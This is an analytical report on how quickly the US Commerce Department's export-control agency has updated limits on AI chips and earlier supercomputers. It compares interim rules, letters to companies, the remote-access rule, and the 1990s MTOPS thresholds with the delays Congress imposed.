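To set a new threshold that applies to everyone, BIS would naturally use an interim final rule. It can choose how much warning to give. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Comments were due the same day, so BIS could not have read them all before companies had to comply.

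The Administrative Conference recommended that agencies using interim final rules always invite comments afterwards, respond to them and make any necessary changes (Federal Register, 1995). BIS usually invites comments, but section 4821 does not require it to respond to them or to replace an interim rule with a final one.

The temporary classification, 0Y521, is for items that no other entry on BIS's control list covers. BIS created it in 2012 with emerging technologies in mind. Before BIS can use it, Commerce, Defense and State must agree that an item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies a control. BIS then publishes a rule, and exporters need a licence to send the item to any country except Canada. The classification lasts a year. BIS can extend it twice, a year at a time, if the government has asked other countries to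 adopt the same control. It can extend it further if the head of BIS finds that national security or foreign policy requires it.

BIS issues these classifications without first proposing them for public comment. It explained in the Federal Register (2012) that advance notice to exporters would probably harm national security. It does show drafts to its technical advisory committees, so some people from industry see them before they become binding.

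0Y521 is of little use for updating a chip limit because advanced chips already have their own entries on the list. It could be more useful for AI models. Mayer Brown suggests that once the government identifies which technical features of a model concern it, BIS could publish a 0Y521 control that applies to all developers.

BIS can also choose notice and comment, as it did when it created the 0Y521 category. It proposed the category on 15 July 2011 as part of a larger package and received 43 comments, 19 of them about 0Y521. It published the final rule on 13 April 2012, almost nine months after the proposal.

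In response to the comments, BIS made the wording of the entries more precise and allowed more exceptions to the licence requirement. Some commenters complained that three years was too long for a temporary control, but BIS decided that three years might sometimes be too short and allowed further extensions.

Nine months is quick for a rule that goes through public comment. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training-compute threshold would still be out of date by a factor of about 2.3 after nine months.

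### What still slows BIS down

Other parts of the government give input before BIS publishes anything. ECRA requires the Commerce Secretary to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy about the control list. The President is also to rely on these departments, along with Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, to review and approve the criteria for adding and removing items.

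Commerce can consult other departments without getting their consent, so on paper it could often go ahead over an objection. But it exercises these powers on the President's behalf, and a department that strongly disagrees can try to take its case to him. ECRA sets no deadline for consulting or for settling disputes. It allows majority votes on some disputed licence applications, including those for emerging technology, but has no similar rule for deciding what goes on the control list. A disagreement about a chip threshold could therefore last longer than a comment period, and the public might never hear about it.

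Section 4821(c) requires the President to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before any amendment to the export regulations, and to explain the reasons for it. It sets no minimum notice period and gives the committees no vote. Elsewhere in ECRA, Congress required officials to give 30 days' notice before they license certain exports to countries that support terrorism. Since Congress set no such period for amendments, notice shortly before publication is probably enough.

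The White House also reviews important rules before publication. Migala notes that the 1993 executive order behind this review exempts most foreign-affairs rules, but it does cover rules on exports of non-military goods. The Federal Register's official record of the AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), lists it as "significant", the category that goes to review. BIS therefore goes through this step, as most domestic regulators do.

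ECRA itself requires a notice-and-comment period when several departments identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security (section 4817 in the U.S. Code). The process must also consider what other countries are developing, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would stop the technology from spreading.

Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* traces the section to 2017 bills that would have let the government's foreign-investment committee review some American investments abroad that might give away sensitive technology. Congress decided to address that concern through export controls instead.

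The process of identifying emerging and foundational technologies under ECRA has been slow. MassPoint's *Commerce Department Opens Process to Identify "Emerging Technologies" for Export Control* (2018) reports that ECRA became law on 13 August 2018 and that BIS first requested comments on emerging technologies on 19 November, with an initial deadline of 19 December. BIS did not request comments on foundational technologies until 27 August 2020, two years after the law passed. Williams Mullen's *Developments in Export Controls on "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies* describes the first group of emerging technologies on the list as long awaited and narrow. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) finds that the government was slow to add explicit AI controls to the list in the six years after ECRA, although it had marked AI as a high-risk emerging technology.

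The comment requirement probably explains only a small part of this. The first comment period lasted less than two months, even after BIS extended it into January 2019, while the delays lasted years. Officials had to decide what counted as an emerging technology and get several departments to agree on what to control. Cremean also thinks they held back on AI software because they expected most controls on it to be ineffective. If so, removing the comment period would not have produced a much longer list.

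BIS can change a chip limit without waiting for this process. According to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, it has always had the power to impose controls that other countries have not adopted. ECRA separately requires Commerce to maintain a control list.

Section 4817 also allows interim controls, including individual letters, and Commerce cited that power in its June letter to Anthropic. As written, however, the power covers technology that the departments have already identified through the section's process, which includes a comment period. It is therefore doubtful that Commerce can use the power to skip prior comment on a technology that has not been through that process.

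### Where the power stops

BIS can act quickly only on activities that ECRA covers. These are exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. Permanent residents and some other protected people, such as refugees, do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

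An American company could train a model in Texas with 10^27 operations, ten times California's threshold, without exporting anything, as long as only citizens and permanent residents handle the technology and the weights stay in the country. ECRA gives BIS no clear power to make that company test the model or to stop the run because it is too large.

A few provisions of ECRA regulate what Americans do even when they export nothing. They cover activities relating to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for making chemical-weapon ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence services. Training a general-purpose model is not on the list. Because the wording on support is broad, the government could argue that a model able to help design a biological weapon supports one of these activities. But that argument would depend on what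 the model can do and who uses it, so it would be a weak basis for a threshold that applied to every large training run.

BIS has more influence over American developers through their foreign employees and customers. If BIS controlled a model's weights, a company would need licences before it could share them with many of its own researchers. Rozenshtein points out that the control would not apply to ordinary users, because the weights stay on the company's servers when customers use a model over the internet. He thinks the control could keep out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem that worries the government.

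It is unclear whether remote use of a model is itself an export. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS clearer power over remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law was inadequate. BIS's November rule on remote computing avoids part of this difficulty by attaching its limit to the export of the chips.

These powers can make it very hard for a company with an international staff to develop a model, as the June letter showed. But they restrict access by nationality, while a safety threshold is supposed to depend on the model. A developer could keep training a dangerous model if it kept foreign nationals away from it.

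## How fast has the United States updated its AI chip limits?

BIS has taken from eight weeks to more than three years to update its AI chip limits, even though the law let it skip prior public comment every time. The eight-week update came in 2022, when BIS turned private letters to two companies into a public rule. The rule on remote access took the longest. BIS asked the public about the problem in October 2023, and the rule took effect in November 2026.

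The update lag for chip limits is usually measured from the date the public learns of a product built to fit under the limit. Some steps have more than one reasonable starting date, and the choice can change the lag by many months.

### The first limits

On 26 August 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. Nvidia told investors five days later in a filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). McGregor's *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (2022) reported that the restrictions also covered Nvidia's rival AMD. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) identifies the notice to Nvidia as an "is informed" letter, which BIS rarely used at the time.

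The letter set its own threshold, which covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips, according to Converge Digest (2022). Two days before the letter arrived, Nvidia had given investors a sales forecast that included about $400 million from China that the new requirement might affect.

BIS can correct a letter almost as quickly as it can send one. The letter to Nvidia also restricted exports that the company needed to finish developing the H100. Within days of Nvidia's filing, the government authorised those exports, along with support for American customers of the A100 until 1 March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022).

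BIS then wrote similar limits into a rule for everyone, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It released this interim final rule on 7 October 2022, and the chip limits took effect on 21 October, eight weeks after Nvidia's letter. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- its score on an early version of TPP was 4,800 or more;
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

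BIS had set the limits almost exactly at the A100's specifications. The chip performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second.

The same rule also controlled equipment for making chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the equipment controls were too urgent for the section 4817 process, which includes a comment period. BIS took comments on the whole rule afterwards, at first until 12 December 2022, and later extended the deadline to 31 January 2023.

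Some companies complained about the speed. One told BIS that the agency's staff did not seem ready to explain the rule, and others asked for more time before such rules take effect. BIS answered in its next chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. BIS had also consulted its technical advisory committees before the 2022 rule.

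BIS took about eight weeks to extend a limit from two companies to everyone, not counting the time the government took to decide that it wanted a limit. Nvidia announced the A100 in May 2020, so buyers in China could order the chip for about two years before the letter. BIS had no AI chip limit to update in those years, but if the A100's launch was the first sign that it needed one, the lag was 27 months.

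### The A800 and H800

Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the connections between chips without reducing their computing speed. In early November 2022, less than three weeks after the limits took effect, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling the A800 in China, essentially an A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in spring 2023.

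The H800 was the larger failure of the two. It kept the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, so it scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800, yet it was still legal to sell. Slower connections make it harder to use thousands of chips together, but engineers can work around much of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

The 2023 rule closed this gap. BIS released it on 17 October, and it took effect on 17 November 2023, a little over 12 months after Nvidia confirmed the A800. BIS explained that it had learned of other chips that could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it controlled. It dropped the data-exchange condition from the limits, so a fast chip could no longer escape by having slow connections. (One of its replies to commenters says that it kept the condition, but the new limits leave it out.)

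BIS kept the figure of 4,800 but gave the measure a clearer definition and its present name. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule did not define an "operation", so two engineers could calculate different scores for the same chip.

With the data-exchange condition gone, a designer might have tried to split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under 4,800. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. The strictest controls now applied to data-centre chips with either

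- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a performance density of about 19. If a designer split it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, well under 4,800. But each would still have a performance density of about 19, so each would need a licence. The designer would have to split the H100 into ten chips to get the TPP of each below 1,600.

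A second tier covered weaker data-centre chips. It began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. For these chips, and for the most powerful ones not meant for data centres, BIS created an exception to the licence requirement. An exporter to China could notify BIS before a sale, and BIS and the other export-control agencies would have 25 days to decide whether the sale qualified. The government could therefore review a new chip in this range without rewriting the limit.

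BIS also exempted chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP was under 4,800, so that the lower limits would not catch more and more gaming chips as these got faster. The exemption did not stop Nvidia from designing another data-centre chip to fit under the limits.

The rule gave companies about a month to prepare, but Nvidia got less than a week. The company told investors that on 23 October the government had made the new licence requirement effective immediately for Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips, including the A800 and H800. As in 2022, a notice to one company took effect before the general rule.

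### The H20

Reports of Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, appeared in November 2023, within weeks of the new rule. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the second tier's threshold of 2,400. Its performance density is about 2.9, just under the 3.2 at which the rule would have covered it despite its TPP. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) describes it as part of a product line that Nvidia explicitly designed to comply with earlier limits.

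The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed, as measured by TPP, but it reads its memory faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350 for the standard H100. The 2023 limits did not cover memory speed, which matters most when a model is answering users, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for each piece of text it produces.

According to Nvidia's filing, the government first told the company on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. On 14 April, the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement came 17 months after the first reports of the chip, which is about 500 days longer than BIS needs to send a letter.

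The lag could arguably be measured from a later date. When BIS chose the 2,400 threshold in 2023, it was mostly worried about training, and the H20 was weak enough at training to leave unrestricted. The chip became more worrying when reasoning models made inference a bigger source of AI ability. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model in September 2024, and counting from then, the lag would be seven months. With either starting date, BIS had the power to send the letter at any point during the lag.

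According to Nvidia, the letter covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its speed of exchanging data with other chips, or a combination of the two. The letter did not lower the TPP limit. BIS had brought back a version of the chip-to-chip speed measure it dropped in 2023 and added memory bandwidth, which it had never used for these limits.

### Three years on remote access

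All these limits applied to buying chips, so a Chinese company that could not get a licence for H100s could still rent time on H100s in Malaysia. BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 had left both rented computing capacity and cloud software outside its regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley.

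In its October 2023 rule, BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were using data centres outside China that held controlled chips. It asked cloud providers and others what further rules it should make, including whether to make providers verify their customers' identities. Comments were due by 18 December 2023.

The rule that followed took effect on 19 November 2026, about 37 months after BIS asked. If training efficiency tripled each year, the computing that a Chinese company had to rent to train a model of a given ability fell about 30-fold over those months.

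BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, then announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS promised a replacement but had not fully worked out what it would contain. Congress also grew impatient, and the House passed its own bill on remote access in January 2026.

The abandoned rule also caused a smaller delay. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries in other countries. After May 2025, it was unclear whether that requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS settled the matter about a year later, with guidance on 31 May 2026. A spokesperson quoted by Tolomia (2026) said that the guidance only clarified requirements in place since 2023.

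The November 2026 rule extended the controls to computing power that companies from China and the other listed countries rent. Its limit of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s but only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

Linked data centres count together. Morrison Foerster describes them as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The limit also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. The owner or operator may then need the licence, even if it had no part in the original sale.

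The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided that these did not pose the same threat. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes American companies that meet reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

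Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public has until 19 January to comment, which leaves BIS about four weeks to read the comments and change the rule before the February deadline. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. Earlier comment might have improved those parts of the rule most.

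### The record

The table gives the lag for each step, counted from the earliest trigger discussed above. For guidance, the date is the day BIS issued it.

| Trigger | Instrument | Effective date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia announces the A100, May 2020 | "Is informed" letters to Nvidia and AMD | 26 August 2022 (Nvidia) | 27 months, though BIS had no AI chip limit to update |
| The letters bind only two companies, August 2022 | Interim final rule | 21 October 2022 | 8 weeks |
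| Nvidia confirms the A800, November 2022 | Interim final rule | 17 November 2023 | 12 months |
| Reports of the H20 appear, November 2023 | Letter to Nvidia | April 2025 | 17 months |
| BIS drops the AI Diffusion Rule and leaves doubt about Chinese-owned subsidiaries, May 2025 | Guidance | 31 May 2026 | 12 months |
| BIS asks for comment on cloud access, October 2023 | Interim final rule | 19 November 2026 | 37 months |

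BIS can also loosen controls quickly. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and the BIS rule took effect 38 days later, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

### Where the time went

Legally required procedure took up very little of this time. BIS chose the waiting periods. The 2022 chip limits took effect 14 days after BIS released them, the 2023 limits after 31 days, and the remote-access rule four days after its announcement on 15 November 2026.

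BIS's request for comment on remote access, which was optional, took two months at the end of 2023. White House review probably took some time too. The executive order behind it generally allows up to 90 days, so a full review would bring the total to about five months. That would leave 32 months in which rulemaking procedure did not delay BIS.

Technical work accounts for more of the 12 months BIS took to deal with the A800. BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule, covering 78 topics, and answered them in the 2023 rule. It also worked with its advisory committees on the new limits. They considered a manual explaining the old calculation, but BIS simplified the calculation instead. The work produced a better measure, and some of it would have been necessary under any procedure.

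It is harder to say how much technical work the remote-access rule needed. BIS had to choose a numerical threshold, decide when separate data centres count as one, and work out how to exclude recommender systems. Its own earlier opinions on cloud computing also posed a legal problem. These are hard questions, but BIS settled the much larger 2023 rule in a year.

Disputes between departments probably explain much of the rest. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That is a strange thing for an agency to say about its own rule, and the Treasury is not even among the departments that ECRA tells Commerce to consult about the control list. The Information had reported in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote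 Access Rule*, citing two people familiar with the process, that Commerce was finishing the rule. Both accounts could be true if the Treasury and the White House took over a draft that Commerce had started, but neither source says so.

The announcement came two days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised Commerce over Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent said the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies that need special permission to receive American goods. But Commerce "has the pen", he said (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). He also said he was frustrated (Associated Press, 2026, *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China*).

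ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and that Trump said he understood both sides. Commerce and the Justice Department replied in a joint statement that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and had sent agents to inspect it in 2025. Megaspeed says it takes American export law extremely seriously.

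The same dispute may have held up the remote-access rule, though this evidence concerns only one company's listing and does not prove it. Megaspeed's business was renting computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which is what the rule restricts. A department that worried about upsetting China over the listing would have had the same reason to delay the rule.

The timing also suggests that politics played a part. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and BIS announced the rule three days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Nobody writes a rule like this in three days, so most of the text must have existed already, but that week it became politically harder to delay.

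### Does skipping comment make BIS fast?

The letters are the best evidence that skipping notice and comment lets BIS act faster. Nvidia needed a licence as soon as the government told it so, and no agency that had to propose a rule first could have acted that quickly. The October 2022 rule also supports the claim. Its limits bound everyone eight weeks after the Nvidia letter, while the 0Y521 category, which BIS first proposed for comment, took almost nine months. If BIS had only proposed the 4,800 limit in October 2022, Chinese companies could also have stockpiled A100s for months while it read the comments.

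The remote-access rule is strong evidence against the claim. BIS had the same exemption for all 37 months, and three years is a long time even for an agency that has to take comments first. BIS also didn't gain much from surprise, since it had announced its interest in 2023 and the House had passed a bill on the subject ten months before the rule. The H20 letter and the May 2026 guidance are further evidence against the claim. Both came a year or more after the first sign of a problem, even though neither required any public procedure.

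The 37 months for remote access should not count as a typical lag for BIS, because remote access was arguably an unusually hard case. BIS was creating a new kind of control, on doubtful legal ground, while two administrations disagreed about the whole approach to chip exports. An agency that only had to change 10^26 to some other number would have an easier job.

But BIS has rarely been able to update a limit just by changing the number. In 2023, it had to replace the data-exchange condition with performance density, and in 2025 it started using memory bandwidth. In 2026, it had to count the chips a customer could use from abroad. Each time, companies had found something the old limit did not measure. A lower TPP limit in 2022 would not have covered the A800, because the chip's TPP was already above 4,800.

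The exemption from comment saves BIS the months that a proposal and comment period would take. That matters a great deal once the government has made up its mind, but it doesn't shorten the time officials spend working out what to measure or arguing about whether to act, which took up most of the time in these cases. The sample is small, though, and biased in favour of letters, because the government sends one only after it has decided what it wants.

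## What happened when Congress slowed updates to computer export limits?

In 1997, Congress made the government wait six months before it could raise one of its limits on computer exports, and later cut the wait to 60 days. For about four months in 1999 and 2000, companies had to notify the government before they could ship some ordinary desktop computers to China. But most of the delay in updating these controls came from other causes, mainly an outdated measure of performance and the time it took to agree on changes with other countries.

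The Commerce Department agency that ran these controls, renamed BIS in 2002, now sets AI chip limits. Then, as now, it could make rules without first seeking public comment. Congress added a report and a waiting period, so the case is evidence about the effect of a statutory delay, not of public comment.

### Limits that ordinary computers outgrew

In the 1990s, the government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The rating came from a formula, so nobody had to test the machine. As GAO's *Export Controls* explains, a higher rating meant more raw speed in principle, but did not tell a buyer how well a given machine would run a given program. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office and now the Government Accountability Office, audits the executive branch for Congress.)

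In 1992, exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The government raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. In January 1996, it sorted countries into four tiers by risk, with about 50 countries in tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters to tier 3 needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military ones, and had to work out for themselves which kind each buyer was.

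American companies soon shipped computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and Chinese military users without licences. Congress responded with section 1211 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997. The section, codified at *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required anyone exporting a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country to notify the Commerce Department first. Several departments then had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter needed a licence.

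The President could change the 2,000 figure only after sending Congress a report. The report had to cover whether other countries sold such computers, all the potential military uses of computers at the new level, and what those uses would mean for national security. The new level could not take effect until 180 days after the report.

The White House had warned that the notices "could create a bureaucratic logjam", according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. A Commerce official had testified that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week. Between February 1998 and March 1999, companies gave notice of 938 exports, or about 16 a week. The number was probably higher because many more machines had passed 2,000 MTOPS by then.

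The wait applied only to this notice level. The executive branch controlled the higher level, above which every exporter to tier 3 needed a licence, and could raise it immediately. The table compares the two levels with the hardware of the time, all in MTOPS, using figures from GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), and McLoughlin and Fergusson.

| Announced | Licence level, civilian buyers in tier 3 | Notice level | Hardware on sale or expected |
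|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000, under the 1997 law | About 500 for a leading chip in late 1998 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 | 2,469 for an Apple desktop chip and 8,983 for an eight-processor server in October 1999 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from August 2000 | 12,251 for an eight-processor server due by July 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000, from February 2001 | 3,000 to 4,000 for the fastest mass-market chip; 26,000 for an eight-processor server due in early 2001 |
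| January 2001 | 85,000 | Same level, after 60 days | About 70,000 for a cluster of ordinary computers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Same level, after 60 days | 190,000 for a planned 32-processor server |

Officials set these levels by forecasting the market. The July 1999 levels of 6,500 and 12,300 are just above the ratings of the four- and eight-processor Intel servers that manufacturers expected to sell a year later. A six-month wait gives officials a good reason to forecast, since a level that fits today's computers will be too low by the time it takes effect. But they forecast the licence level in the same way, even though it had no waiting period.

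### What the wait cost

Apple introduced a desktop computer above 2,000 MTOPS in September 1999. The President had already proposed a notice level of 6,500, but it could not take effect before 23 January 2000. At a hearing in October, Dan Hoydysh complained on behalf of the computer industry that six months was longer than the life cycle of many products (House Armed Services Committee, *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports*, 1999).

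Exporters had to name the final buyer in the ten-day notice, but manufacturers often sold through a chain of distributors and did not know who that would be. Hoydysh said some companies had lost sales, and others had removed features to get their computers under the limit.

By his figures, the rating of a leading chip had risen from about 500 to 1,700 MTOPS in a year. At that rate, chips would improve by a factor of 1.8 during a six-month wait and 1.2 during a 60-day wait.

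Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, told the same hearing that the system was working and Congress should leave it alone. The reviewing departments had objected to 101 of the 938 proposed exports. Of these, 16 later got licences and six did not. The government returned the other 79 applications without a decision, which in effect blocked the sales. Milhollin said one blocked sale would have gone to an institute in Harbin that makes parts for Chinese missiles. He also said the industry had predicted in 1995 that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997, but that they still were not.

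The delay had some value because it kept the old notice level, and therefore these checks, in place for longer. The average computer approved for export to tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999 was rated at about 3,600 MTOPS, so the new level of 6,500 would end the notices for most such exports.

Congress sided partly with the industry. A bill described in the U.S. Congress' *Bill Summary & Status for the 106th Congress* would have cut the wait for new levels from 180 days to 30. In October 2000, Congress cut it to 60, not counting days after it adjourned for the session. The 60-day wait applied only to levels the President submitted from then on, so the notice level announced in August 2000 still didn't take effect until February 2001.

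The government still changed the limits often despite the wait, and the pace of updates depended more on how often officials chose to act than on how long they then had to wait. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. Most came in the last two years of that period, when the law was in force. The longest gap between revisions ran from January 1996 to July 1999, and the law did not yet exist for the first 22 months of that gap.

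### Reports without good reasons

Congress wanted both a pause and an explanation, but it got much less explanation than it had asked for. GAO reviewed the President's reports and found fault with them every time.

The July 1999 report did not assess how the computers newly freed from controls might affect national security. It justified the increase on the grounds that these computers were too widely available to control, but it did not define "widely available" or "uncontrollable". Eight-processor Intel machines, which it treated as uncontrollable, had gone on sale only that summer. The August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new level.

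The January 2002 increase, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, had the weakest basis. The President's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available early that year, and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted them and found that only one, Unisys, made such a server. Commerce had relied on what the industry told it and had not done its own study of foreign supply. Commerce replied that its review was thorough and included an analysis of the world market, but it gave GAO no documents to show this.

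The reasoning for the 1996 increase, which came before the law, was also weak. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had already criticised the study behind it for lacking evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. The reporting rule at least gave GAO something to check the government against, but none of these findings stopped an increase.

Shortening the wait to 60 days also made outside review less useful. Congress still had time to object to problems it already knew about, but auditors did not have enough time to find others. GAO published its criticism of the July 1999 report that November, while the new notice level was still on hold. Its review of the January 2002 increase came out in August, five months after the new limit had taken effect.

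### A measure written into law

MTOPS had become a poor measure of computer performance well before the government replaced it. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how fast a computer fetched data from memory and how well its parts were connected. At a meeting in December 1997, experts from government, industry and universities found that computers' real performance could differ from their ratings by a factor of two.

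A limit on single machines also did nothing about clusters, in which many ordinary computers work together. By 1999, people had used parts anyone could buy to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the licence level set a year later. BIS now uses aggregate TPP to deal with a similar problem in AI chips. Clusters were imperfect substitutes for single machines, though. Experts told GAO that they were harder to run than to build, because users had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do.

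GAO also collected ideas for limits that would adjust as computers got faster. One would have required a licence for any computer powerful enough to rank among the world's top 500. Another, from Sandia National Laboratory, would have set the limit at a multiple of the speed of whatever processor had recently entered mass production. Officials would have checked the market every six months. Critics doubted that the sales data would be reliable, and one official objected that such an index would have nothing to do with national security.

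The law made it harder to replace MTOPS as the measure of computer performance. Section 1211 named both MTOPS and "composite theoretical performance", the formula used to calculate it, and in 2002 the Commerce Secretary said that only Congress could replace or eliminate the measure. President Clinton had called for an end to the controls in January 2001 but kept them because the law required them. In May 2003, the House rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207.

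In the end, the executive branch changed the measure anyway. Commerce convened a panel of experts in 2004, and they chose a formula called adjusted peak performance, or APP. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, and gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers:

APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × N

V is the combined peak speed of a computer's vector processors, and N is that of its other processors, both in trillions of operations per second (teraflops). The result is in weighted teraflops. In February 2006, President Bush reported a new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a computer without vector processors would reach at 2.5 teraflops.

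He did this with the same kind of report that section 1211 required for a new level, even though the law still referred to MTOPS, so the legal obstacle was apparently smaller than Commerce had thought. A wait of 60 or even 180 days was minor compared with the more than ten years that had passed since a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments first called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls.

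The explanations did not improve with the new formula. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006), officials could not document how they had arrived at the 0.75 threshold. Since 2002, Commerce had attached extensive conditions to licences for 29 computers, and 28 of them would now need no licence and carry no conditions. Defense replied that analysing every military use, as the law required, was impractical.

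### Waiting for other countries

The 2016 update shows which steps took time in a routine case. In December 2015, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to raise the limit from 8.0 to 12.5 weighted teraflops. Wassenaar is a group of exporting states, 41 at the time, that keeps common lists of military and dual-use goods to control. It revises the lists once a year, and every member has to agree to a change.

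Obama (2016) notified Congress of the new level on 1 June, in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on Digital Computer Exports*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) published the rule on 20 September, 111 days after the letter, and it took effect the same day. The law required 60 of those days, about a fifth of the roughly nine months between the Wassenaar agreement and the rule.

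The remaining 51 days after the letter may have had little to do with computers. BIS put the new limit into a much larger rule, which revised 58 entries on its control list and added two more. It could have published the computer limit separately at the end of July.

About six months passed between the Wassenaar agreement and the President's letter, and the law did not require that gap either. When Wassenaar adopted the APP formula in December 2005, the President's report followed within about two months. In 2017, President Trump let the Commerce Secretary send these reports, which removed one step.

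Wassenaar can also cause delay before its members agree, because a proposal that misses one year's meeting may have to wait for the next. But its decisions do not bind the United States. In January 2002, the US government raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS while the other members stayed at 28,000. This gave American companies an advantage over their competitors, but State Department officials worried that it would be harder to get agreement on other controls later.

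When a country tightens a limit alone, its companies lose sales that foreign rivals may pick up. Its government therefore has a stronger reason to wait for Wassenaar when tightening a limit than when loosening one, at least for products that other countries can supply.

### When a limit has to come down

All these changes loosened the controls. While a looser limit is on hold, the stricter one still applies, and the delay mostly hurts exporters. In the 1990s they could usually still make the sale after ten days. A delay before a stricter limit takes effect is more dangerous because buyers can stock up in the meantime.

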